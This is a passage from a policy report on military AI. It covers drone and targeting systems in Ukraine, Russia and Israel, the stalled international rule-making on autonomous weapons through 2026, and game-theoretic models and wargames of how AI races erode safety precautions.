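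China also wants a larger role in writing the rules. Mokry (2025), in *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*, reads the white paper as a bid to shape norms in new fields such as AI and space. At the end of June 2026, Zhou Bo, a retired PLA colonel, said China and the United States should lead the rule-making instead of waiting for Europe (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*). In September, Defence Minister Dong Jun called for more dialogue as rivalry in AI and space grows (CNA, 2026, *Greater dialogue as AI, outer space rivalries grow*).

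### Russia and Ukraine

Neither Russia nor Ukraine makes frontier AI models or the most advanced chips, yet other armies now study both. Russia's Lancet, a drone that circles until it finds something to attack, uses a small computer from the American company Nvidia to recognise targets in the last part of its flight. Ukraine's Avengers software scans drone video and was flagging about 12,000 Russian targets a week in 2024. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites the Lancet and Avengers as evidence that the war has become a laboratory for military AI. Ukraine also used tools from Palantir, another American company, to combine commercial satellite images with secret intelligence during its 2022 campaign to retake Kherson.

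The most useful AI on the front is terminal guidance, a modest tool that takes over for the last stretch of a drone's flight, when jamming is often worst. It reportedly raises the share of drones that reach their target from about 15 to about 75 per cent. If so, an army needs fewer than one and a half drones for each one that arrives, instead of almost seven, and a guided drone is worth buying even at several times the price of an unguided one. The real gain may be smaller, since crews may save guided drones for targets that the software recognises well.

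Full autonomy is still rare. Wang and colleagues noted that most drones in the war have a human pilot and do not coordinate with one another. According to Kempkey and colleagues, neither side had fielded a fully autonomous swarm by August 2026.

Russia uses a set of small programs that each do one job, and has not tried to build one large network in the American style. *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) describes several of them: Glaz extracts a target's coordinates from drone video, Groza calculates how to aim the guns, and ZOV Maps shows where units are. This approach is less ambitious than Maven, but a unit can adopt one program without waiting for the rest. In 2025 Russia began collecting drone video, flight data, strike results and the records of individual operators on a large scale. This data could later train better software.

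Ukraine was the first to reorganise, making its Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch of the armed forces in 2024. Russia set up Rubikon, a centre that develops drone tactics and trains specialist units, in the same year, and announced in November 2025 that it had formed its own unmanned branch. This was about a year and a half after Ukraine, close to the lag of one and a half to two years that Russian officials have admitted. The United States announced its Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026.

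Russia and Ukraine copy each other's equipment faster than they copy each other's ways of organising forces. In 2024 Russian units began using large numbers of drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which makes them immune to radio jamming. Ukrainian units had their own within about a year. Each side can examine the other's wreckage, and both have bought many of the same commercial parts from China. Kempkey and colleagues report that the war has cut development times from years to months.

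Russia's partners also learn from its battlefield experience. China supplies an estimated 80 per cent of the critical electronics in Russian drones, and North Korea has agreed to send up to 12,000 workers to a Russian factory that builds drones of Iran's Shahed type. Kempkey and colleagues describe Russia, China, North Korea and Iran as a learning community that trades battlefield experience as well as parts. China may gain the most, because its own researchers say they lack combat data.

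Drones account for an estimated 70 to 80 per cent of casualties in the war in Ukraine, but they do not suit every war. The front in Ukraine has moved slowly, and most targets lie within a few dozen kilometres of the pilot. A war over Taiwan would begin across more than 100 kilometres of sea, which small drones cannot cross without something to carry them.

### Israel

Israel has used at least two systems to suggest targets in Gaza. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures. Lavender scored residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, according to intelligence officers who spoke to the Israeli magazine +972. Mishra and colleagues report that the two systems draw on satellite images, intercepted communications and drone footage.

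The military has been fairly open about how much faster this makes it. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said in 2023 that analysts used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that a new system had produced 100 a day during the May 2021 war.

The most serious allegations come from six intelligence officers whom +972 interviewed for an April 2024 article. They said Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war that began in October 2023, and that the army knew it was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were marked in error. Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. Some said commanders allowed them to kill 15 or 20 civilians in an attack on a single junior militant.

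The Israeli military denies using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It describes the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and says analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that an attack would be lawful.

Outsiders cannot tell which account is right without the military's records, but the two are more compatible than they seem. An army can require an independent check and still have officers who complete it in 20 seconds. Some of the gravest allegations also concern human choices. If the officers' account is right, commanders, not Lavender, decided how many civilian deaths were acceptable, and the software gave them enough names to apply that decision thousands of times.

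Israel, too, relies on American technology. The Associated Press reported in 2025 that the Israeli military's use of AI from Microsoft and OpenAI had risen to nearly 200 times its pre-war level by March 2024. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some services to an Israeli military intelligence unit after reports that the unit had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's servers. An American company could thus restrict an ally's intelligence unit, at least until the unit found another supplier.

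### Do regional wars set precedents for great powers?

Kempkey and colleagues argue that wars outside the great powers weaken the norms that restrain them. Such wars often take place where rules are vague or unenforced. If the combatants use autonomous weapons, spread AI-generated disinformation or pass AI-enabled arms to militias, these practices become normal faster than diplomats can write treaties.

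Kempkey and colleagues treat regional wars as a multiplier on the existing risk of great-power war, where a value of 1 would mean no effect. In an invented example, if a serious crisis between great powers had a 10 per cent chance of occurring each year and one such crisis in 20 led to war, the annual risk would be 0.5 per cent, and a multiplier of 1.2 would raise it to 0.6 per cent. They do not estimate the actual multiplier. They think it is probably above 1 and will grow as AI improves, but they are much less sure of its size, and they accept that norms sometimes survive violations.

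Their evidence is stronger on the spread of weapons than on the decay of norms. One of the studies they cite on how norms collapse concerns torture, where a great power, the United States, itself did much to weaken the norm.

Some practices seen in earlier regional wars were later repeated in wars between the great powers, and others were not. In the 1930s Italy used poison gas in Ethiopia, and German and Italian aircraft bombed Spanish towns. During the Second World War the great powers bombed one another's cities on a huge scale, but in Europe they did not use gas against each other on the battlefield. Governments had condemned both practices beforehand, but bombing seemed to offer a way to win, while gas seemed to offer little advantage against an enemy ready to retaliate with it. Regional wars can also help bring about limits on the great powers. Iraq's use of chemical weapons in the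 1980s, against Iran and its own Kurds, added to the pressure for the 1993 treaty banning them.

So far, there is more sign that military AI practice is loosening restraints on states than binding them. In its white paper, China cited drone swarms and AI-assisted systems in recent regional conflicts as evidence that war is changing, and soon afterwards said that its own forces follow global trends. The United States had been developing Maven since 2017, so it did not need Gaza as a precedent. Israel's denials also limit what other states can cite. Because Israel does not admit to 20-second reviews, another government cannot cite its example to defend them as lawful, though that government's officers could still adopt the method.

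Ukraine may have set the precedent that bears most directly on strategic stability. In June 2025 it smuggled 117 drones into Russia on lorries and attacked bases that held nuclear-capable bombers. Ukraine's security service said that the drones could switch to AI guidance if they lost their signal. American officials estimated that the drones hit as many as 20 aircraft and destroyed about ten. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons. Another state might conclude that it could also attack part of a nuclear force with cheap conventional drones and escape nuclear retaliation. That inference would be reckless because it rests on a single attack, which never endangered Russia's missiles and submarines.

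### Imitation, adaptation or counter-strategy

Counter-strategy describes China best, even though China uses American terms. Its theory of victory depends on breaking the kind of network that the United States fights with. The label is imperfect because China is also building a network of its own, and a state that only wanted to counter the United States could spend less. If the PLA comes to value its AI mainly for running its own forces, adaptation will be the better description.

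Ukraine is a clear case of adaptation. It combined American software and commercial parts with cheap drones because it was short of shells and soldiers. Russia is closer to imitation, but of Ukraine and Iran, and it has shown little interest in an American-style command network.

Israel's practice looks most like the American one, in that software proposes targets in bulk and people formally approve them. This is weak evidence of copying, since Israel had its own intelligence agencies and engineers and a different enemy. It is safer to say that Israel adapted the approach, especially if the reports about scoring individuals are accurate.

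The United States has also begun to imitate other states. In December 2025 it deployed LUCAS, a cheap attack drone modelled on Iran's Shahed, to the Middle East.

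## How proposed rules for military AI have fared in international forums

In 2023 the United States proposed rules for military AI, which about sixty states endorsed. By 2026 it had stopped promoting them, declined to endorse a similar text that most of its allies accepted, and helped keep talks in Geneva from becoming treaty negotiations. The United States led in AI throughout this period, so its lead cannot explain the change.

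### The Political Declaration

The State Department released its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy in February 2023 and a revised version that November. States that endorse it agree to check whether their military AI complies with international law, build auditable systems, reduce unintended bias, train users, test the systems for safety, and keep an appropriate level of human judgement. CNAS noted that these commitments built on existing Pentagon policies, including Directive 3000.09 and the five ethical principles of 2020. The United States was therefore asking other states to adopt practices it had already committed to.

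The February version also committed states to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The November version left out this commitment, although such control was already American policy.

The declaration is not a treaty. It creates no legal obligations or inspections, and a government can endorse it without asking its parliament. China, Russia and India have not endorsed it. In July 2026 Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* reported that the United States, the declaration's sponsor, had suspended its work on it despite considerable interest from like-minded states. The text still exists, but the United States is no longer recruiting new members or helping existing ones carry it out.

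### Three summits on responsible military AI

The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits in 2023 on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The summits cover all military AI, including decision-support systems, whereas the talks in Geneva are about weapons.

The first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) met in The Hague in February 2023 and drew some 2,000 delegates, according to the Government of the Netherlands (2023). Courthouse News reported that it produced a 25-point "call to action", including a pledge that humans would remain responsible and accountable for decisions when using AI. The Dutch foreign minister, Wopke Hoekstra (2023), told the closing event that more than 60 countries had endorsed it. Just Security's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* counted 57, including every permanent member of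 the UN Security Council except Russia. The organisers had not invited Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine. Israel attended but did not sign, according to TechSpot.

The United States and China both signed the summit's call for responsible use of military AI, but the United States used the summit to present its own declaration, while China recommended working through the UN, according to the South China Morning Post's *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military artificial intelligence*.

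At the second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, 61 states supported a "Blueprint for Action", according to the South Korean Foreign Ministry's *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024). The blueprint gave more practical guidance than the call to action but was no more binding. China sent a delegation and joined the ministers' discussion but chose not to support the text, according to Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024).

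The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. More than 80 delegations from countries and international organisations attended, according to *Spanish MFA closes world's largest debate on responsible use of military AI* (Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). Only about 35 states backed the final text, "Pathways to Action", at the time, but the official list in the ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) now includes 45.

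| Summit | Endorsing states, by official count | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | More than 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, 2024 | 61 | Yes | No |
| A Coruña, 2026 | 45 | No | No |

Most of America's allies endorsed the text even though the United States did not. The 45 endorsing states include 24 of the other 31 members of NATO, as well as Japan and South Korea. They also include three nuclear-armed states: Britain, France and Pakistan. Poland and the three Baltic states did not endorse it. They may be wary of new limits while Russia threatens them, as their decision to leave the landmine treaty suggests, but Finland also decided to leave that treaty and still endorsed the text.

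Neither the United States nor China signed in 2026. In an essay written a week after the summit, Horowitz and Kahn attributed this to great-power tension and doubts about alliances, even within NATO, which they argued had weakened the incentive to make joint commitments. UDLAP's Observatorio Global summarises the essay in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*.

That explains the general decline better than it explains the American or Chinese refusal. The summit opened less than four weeks after Hegseth's AI strategy put speed first, and a promise of caution would have fitted poorly with that strategy. The Trump administration also objects to international AI governance more broadly, although Just Security notes that it has not rejected these summits as firmly as it has rejected a role for the UN. China had already declined to support the Seoul text, at a time when relations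 with Washington were different and the United States was still signing. China's refusal more likely reflects its preference for the UN, where every state has a seat and Western governments do not decide who is invited.

The summits will go on without either of them for now. Kenya plans to host the fourth in Nairobi in April 2027.

### What states argue about in Geneva

The CCW, adopted in 1980, is a general treaty to which states attach protocols on particular weapons. It has 128 member states and five protocols, including one on blinding lasers. The most recent dates from 2003.

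Because the forum's members decide by consensus, Belarus or Panama has in principle as much power to block a text as the United States. In practice, a state seldom needs to reject a whole text. It can object to one word at a time, and the others will often accept weaker wording to avoid ending the meeting without an agreement.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons for more than a decade, and since 2017 they have done so in a formal group of experts. Support is growing for a two-part treaty, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the SIPRI Yearbook. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with the laws of war and place limits on all others. The ban would add little by itself, since using a weapon that cannot tell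 soldiers from civilians is already illegal, so the treaty's effect would depend largely on the limits.

The definition of an autonomous weapon determines which weapons the limits would cover. China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in it. Most other states wanted to remove the word, arguing that it could exempt weapons that injure people or destroy objects without killing anyone. States also disagreed over whether an autonomous weapon must identify, select and engage its targets, or only select and engage them. India, Japan and Singapore wanted the definition to require all three, partly to keep guided missiles out of the discussion. Under their definition, a drone that chose among vehicles people had already identified might not be covered.

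In 2025 most states accepted a compromise phrase on the human role, "context-appropriate human control and judgment". It combines "control", the word treaty supporters favour, with "judgment", the word in the American directive. It also adopts the directive's idea that the right amount of human involvement depends on the circumstances. The United States accepted control and judgment as useful guidance but denied that existing law requires them, while Austria, Pakistan and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) held that it does.

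The experts agreed on a final report in September 2026, after Russia, the United States and others had insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), which supports a treaty, the final version no longer mentioned the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Reliability and traceability are two of the Pentagon's five principles for AI. This suggests that a state may adopt a standard in its own policy, which it can revise alone, but still oppose letting others make that standard law.

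### The Review Conference of November 2026

Support for negotiations had been growing. In September 2025, 42 CCW members said they were ready to negotiate an instrument, without specifying whether it should be binding. By the end of one session in 2026, more than 70 states took that position, according to the peace organisation WILPF. During the Review Conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of binding rules or open to negotiating them (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

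In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on an AI weapons treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*, reports that they wanted to produce a draft protocol in 25 days of talks in 2027. The Peruvian ambassador, Elmer Schialer, who was to chair the relevant committee, then proposed a slower timetable of 15 days in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028.

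Russia opposed any negotiations. It argued that existing law already governs autonomous weapons and that any talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. The United States preferred voluntary norms, according to the legal news service Jurist. Dawn reported that the Pentagon had said in 2025 that it was not convinced existing law was insufficient, and that autonomous weapons might pose less risk to civilians than conventional ones. The risk may be lower when a weapon that recognises tanks well is used in an empty desert, but this is much less certain in a city. Most governments replied that the laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind.

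China says it favours a binding treaty on lethal autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that the treaty would exempt most real weapons. Just Security expects China to be cautious about any rule that would constrain its current military advantages. Three weeks before the conference, Israel had voted against a UN resolution calling for negotiations. It had also questioned whether the compromise phrase on human control would apply to a weapon's design or only to its use.

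Russia disrupted the first day of the conference, Monday 16 November, by blocking the agenda. According to *Russian bid to sideline the EU threatens to derail AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026), diplomats had expected Russia to object to letting observers such as the European Union speak. A clear majority still backed Schialer's proposal that week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what happened to it. Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, but the account of the wording is specific.

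| Time | Proposed task for the expert group |
|---|---|
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol |
| Thursday evening | Negotiate, or only "consider and formulate", a protocol or one or more "instruments" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term nobody could explain |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiate an instrument that includes prohibitions and restrictions |
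| Saturday, 3:30 | Elaborate an instrument |

Each change removed a commitment. A protocol is a binding treaty, while an instrument can be any agreed document. Negotiating means seeking an agreement between governments, but a group can "elaborate" a text without any government having promised to accept it. Russia's chief delegate reportedly said that Moscow had given no authority to agree to negotiations. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), citing the Guardian, reports that the conference ended just before 5 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

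The experts now have until the end of 2028 to draft an instrument by consensus. States will wait until it is drafted to decide whether it should be a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had wanted negotiations on a treaty to begin in 2026.

The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the result a "significant step forward", while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it an achievement but acknowledged that it might fall short, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

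Thöni has a point, though a small one. The previous mandate asked the experts only for "a set of elements of an instrument", according to the UN's disarmament office, UNODA (2025), and the new one asks for the instrument itself. But Russia and the United States have given up nothing, because any state can still block the text or, if it survives, stop it from becoming law.

### Votes in the General Assembly

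No state has a veto in the UN General Assembly, so its votes are a better guide to how many governments want new rules. On 1 December 2025 the Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, for a resolution calling on CCW members to complete their work "with a view to future negotiations". Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against, and China abstained. A year earlier, the United States had voted for a similar resolution and Israel had abstained. Bruun and colleagues attribute the shift partly to the change of administration in Washington.

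On the same day, the Assembly voted 167 to 5 to hold informal talks on military AI in general. China voted in favour this time, and Russia and the United States again voted against.

The latest vote was on 29 October 2026 in the First Committee, where all members consider disarmament resolutions before the full Assembly does. This time the resolution asked the CCW to "advance to negotiations". Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports a vote of 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions. Belarus, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. The sponsors therefore lost almost no support by strengthening their request.

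About 84 per cent of the UN's members voted for that resolution. But as with the anti-satellite vote, the opponents include some of the states that matter most, and many supporters have no such weapons to give up.

The informal talks on military AI took place in Geneva in June 2026. The United States stayed away, having argued that it would be a gross violation of national sovereignty for the UN to determine AI's future. China attended and used the American absence to accuse the United States of supervising its AI companies poorly. Russia also attended and proposed, perhaps mischievously according to Just Security, moving the subject to the UN Disarmament Commission. The commission works by consensus, and American objections had kept it from meeting formally that year.

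### Are non-binding rules better than none?

Defenders of voluntary rules can cite the number of governments that have endorsed them. The American declaration and the call to action in The Hague each gathered about sixty, while the CCW has not produced a protocol in 23 years. Governments can endorse a declaration without ratifying anything, and CNAS saw the American text's broad wording as a strength because many countries could easily agree to it. The United States and China both endorsed the Hague call to action, which no treaty proposal on autonomous weapons has achieved.

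An obvious objection is that these rules least constrain the states whose restraint matters most. Russia has endorsed neither the US declaration nor any of the three summit texts. By 2025 it had deployed some 3,000 Veter drones that can find and attack targets on their own, according to data from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a treaty. China signed the first summit text but not the later two. The United States signed two, and its own declaration committed it to testing. It later listed testing and certification among the areas where Pentagon officials should remove obstacles, and it could do so without withdrawing from any of these agreements.

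A treaty would not have bound Russia either, unless Russia joined it. But it could hold a state like the United States to its commitments after an election, because leaving a treaty is a public act with legal consequences, while a voluntary text can lapse if officials just stop working on it.

Voluntary rules are still useful among states that already intend to be careful. Allies that agree on how to test a targeting system and how much human review it needs are less likely to disagree about a strike when they fight together. This would make accidents within an alliance less likely, but it does little for the relations between rivals on which strategic stability depends. The number of states endorsing the declaration does not show even this benefit. Better evidence would be that a government with no legal review of military AI created one after endorsing the declaration.

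### The power to set rules and the power to stop them

The United States influenced other states' norms while it was trying to. It persuaded about sixty states to endorse practices taken largely from its own policies. The Geneva compromise on human control also resembles American wording, though other states had their own reasons for wanting a flexible standard. This influence did not extend to China or Russia, and maintaining it required work that a new administration could stop.

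Blocking a proposed rule is easier than getting one adopted because it takes only one objection at one meeting. But the November conference is poor evidence of American power to block. The reported objections on the last night came from Russia, which would probably have stopped a mandate to negotiate a treaty even if the United States had supported one. The United States got an outcome close to what it wanted, and Russia took most of the blame.

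Every CCW member has a veto, regardless of how advanced its technology is. A military lead matters because it makes other governments reluctant to negotiate elsewhere. They could start negotiations in the General Assembly, or outside the UN as Canada did with landmines, and neither Russia nor the United States could prevent it. Until 2026 most of them preferred to work in the CCW, where the main military powers take part, than to negotiate another ban without those powers.

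That preference may not last. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the expert group, warned in March 2026 that some countries might pursue a breakaway treaty if CCW members failed to agree, Le Poidevin of Reuters reported. Supporters of a wider UN process on military AI must also choose whether to require consensus or proceed without it. Just Security suggests that a promise to decide by consensus might bring in Russia and the United States, but it would also give each of them a veto.

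## How racing changes the risks that a leader accepts

No treaty deals specifically with military AI, so each government decides for itself how much testing is enough. A government that fears falling behind has a reason to test less. Mathematical models of this temptation help show when a lead makes a state more careful.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a given capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. The losing teams never switch on an AI, so their precautions make no difference.

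A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by a gap Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can win only by cutting its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, so overtaking is worth almost *s* − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The laggard therefore lets the leader win if

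*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing the race, so it chooses

*s* = min(1, Δ/*e*).

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula, though they explain it in words and leave out the algebra.

With enmity *e* = 0.5 and a gap of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the laggard could overtake with a safety of just under 0.4, which is worth more to the laggard than the 0.3 it would get by letting the leader win. A wider gap lets the leader choose more safety. A gap of 0.4 allows a safety of 0.8, and a gap of 0.5 or more allows complete safety. Greater enmity reduces the safety that the leader can choose. At *e* = 1, a gap of 0.4 allows a safety of only 0.4.

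The leader takes these risks because a rival is close behind, and the laggard can have this effect even if it loses. In the first example, the laggard sets its own safety at 0.2, which brings its score level with the leader's. The leader wins ties in this model, but it would lose if it took any extra precaution. Adding more teams usually raises the danger because it makes a close rival more likely.

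The numbers have no real-world units, so nobody can say whether an American lead of seven months in AI models is a gap of 0.1 or 0.6. The formula can therefore show whether a change increases or reduces safety, but not how safe anyone is.

### What rivals know about each other

Suspicion feeds arms races, so one might expect states that can see each other's progress to take fewer risks. In this model they may take more. Armstrong and colleagues assume that each team's capability is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and a maximum, µ. A larger µ means that capability counts for more in the race and skipping precautions for less. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

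| Enmity (*e*) | Maximum capability (µ) | Neither team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Knowing a rival's capability can make disaster more likely. In the last row, for example, two strong teams might have capabilities of 1.8 and 1.7. If each knows only its own capability, the leader expects to win and chooses a safety level of 0.9, so the chance of disaster is 10 per cent. If each also knows the other's capability, the leader sees that its lead is only 0.1 and cuts its safety level to 0.1, which raises the chance of disaster to 90 per cent.

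Knowing a rival's capability makes a leader more cautious when the rival is far behind. If the leader's capability is 1 and its rival's is 0.1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5 when it knows only its own capability and 0.9 when it also knows its rival's. Teams are safest when they know neither their own capability nor their rival's, because they can't tell whether cutting corners would change the result.

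In this model the smallest lead in score guarantees victory, which is unrealistic for research. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their version the chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × lead in score)),

where *m* measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52 per cent chance of winning if *m* is 1, 73 per cent if *m* is 10, and near certainty if *m* is 100. As *m* grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches min(1, Δ/*e*), which confirms the derivation above.

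Decisive races are usually more dangerous in this model, because giving up a little safety raises the chance of victory by more. Letting rivals know each other's capabilities increases the danger only when the race is highly decisive. In one simulation the threshold was *m* = 6, where a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with the nuclear age. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the uncertainty had shrunk, and the American and British governments believed a bomb was within reach. In 1945 the Americans went ahead with the first nuclear test even though some of their physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, which calculations had shown was unlikely.

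Emery-Xu and colleagues use the race to build intercontinental missiles as an example of harmful ignorance. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that the Soviet Union might have prevented this race by credibly sharing information about its arsenal, but it had little wish to reveal how few missiles it had.

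These cases illustrate the model but barely test it, because each has other explanations and a state can build more missiles without building them carelessly.

Military AI combines the cases in the table. Anyone can test the models that American and Chinese companies release, so both governments know that the gap in published models is small. They know much less about the software in each other's headquarters. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors could measure neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that nobody has a comparable way to check an AI system.

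Steckler judges that targeting software brought the United States no strategic success against Iran, so the software does not look very decisive so far. If both governments drew that lesson, they would have little reason to skip tests. But Vice President Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", according to Lawfare. Anyone who believes that has an *e* close to 1. Hegseth, whose January memorandum put speed first, seems to think *m* is high as well.

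Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that hype about rapid and certain progress could make a race more dangerous. As an example, they cited the excitement over language models, which they thought premature in 2023 because experts still expected human-level AI to be decades away. Progress since then has made this a poor example, but the warning still applies to any military use whose value officials overestimate.

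### What the models leave out

In both models one side wins and the race ends, but armed forces rarely compete that way. Usually both sides field their systems, neither gains a decisive victory, and either side's system can fail. Emery-Xu and colleagues partly allow for this in a variant where the loser's precautions also affect the chance of disaster. Each side then gets only part of the benefit of its own care, so it takes less care. If the rivals are complete enemies (*e* = 1), know nothing about their capabilities and contribute equally to the danger, each chooses half as much safety as it would if only the winner's precautions mattered, provided that the original level was below the maximum. But a race without a decisive prize also gives states less reason to cut corners.

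The models also assume that a disaster hurts everyone equally. That might be true of an accident that started a nuclear war, but not of a drone that crashes or a targeting program that fires on its owner's troops. Suppose a failure hurts only the state that fielded the system, and the laggard values the leader's failure at 0.75, halfway between its own success and the leader's. With the earlier numbers (*e* = 0.5 and a gap of 0.2), the leader can raise its safety level to 0.76, rather than 0.4, before the laggard has any reason to overtake. The laggard is content to let the leader take the risk because it wouldn't share the harm from a failure.

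Armies have their own reasons to avoid many kinds of accident. Testing can improve performance as well as safety, since software that mistakes lorries for tanks wastes missiles and endangers civilians. In the models, testing cannot do both, because every gain in safety reduces performance by an equal amount.

These models also assume that rivals race only once. Armed forces update their software for years, so a state that catches its rival cutting corners on safety can respond in the next round, and that prospect might keep both careful. This works only if each can see what the other is doing, so openness has a benefit that a model of a single race leaves out.

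*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) examines when states deploy a technology before they have learned to make it safe. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in an earlier version of this work, a larger gap between leader and laggard lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. This contradicts the simpler formula, in which a larger gap never makes the leader less safe. A likely reason is that a laggard may field something dangerous if it sees no other way to compete. Hatz also highlights the result that investing in safety can increase the total risk if it encourages states to deploy immature systems sooner.

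Militaries also skip tests for reasons other than rivalry. Scharre's *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American military aircraft. Under pressure to stay on schedule, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. In April 2000 that condition caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme manager blamed the need to meet a funding deadline, which was a matter of domestic politics that a treaty with China would not have changed.

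Militaries also tolerate accidents that might put a civilian company out of business. More than 5,000 American service members died in accidents outside combat between 2006 and 2020, nearly a third of all deaths in the services. Scharre notes that the armed forces regard such losses as tragic but unavoidable. A state may therefore accept a good deal of risk to its own troops even when no rival is close to catching up.

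### Intelligence Rising

Role-playing games offer another way to study racing. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 sessions of one such game, Intelligence Rising, between September 2020 and July 2024, and report on them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Usually eight to twelve people took part in each session. Two teams represented the American and Chinese governments, and two represented technology companies.

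Each turn represents two years. A team chooses up to two policy actions, such as proposing a treaty or launching a cyberattack, and divides its research effort among technologies that lead towards "radically transformative AI". Such AI would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Teams choose at the same time and can keep their choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, often by rolling dice. If a team deploys the most advanced AI, a final check determines whether it is safe.

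No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of an imminent safety concern, although the facilitator offered that choice in almost every game. Companies spent much of their time persuading governments that safety mattered, but often left their own safety work until the end. Several teams often reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn. In quite a few games, the runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from finishing first. In a few games, teams agreed to slow down or develop the technology together, and usually at least one party cheated.

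The games did not always end badly. They went better when governments began to build trust early, and when players paused research before reaching the most advanced systems. This suggests that restraint is easier to agree on while those systems are still far off, as one would expect if a race becomes more decisive near its end.

The refusal to delay fits the models well because the teams were often close together and believed the prize was enormous. But the games were designed to explore a race and are weak evidence that real governments would behave the same way. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that the three facilitators who helped design the game also judged the players' actions and wrote up the results, and so may have pushed the stories in particular directions. Only 17 of the 43 games have a completed record form. The designers also made AI advance faster than they themselves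 expected, to make an impression on the players.

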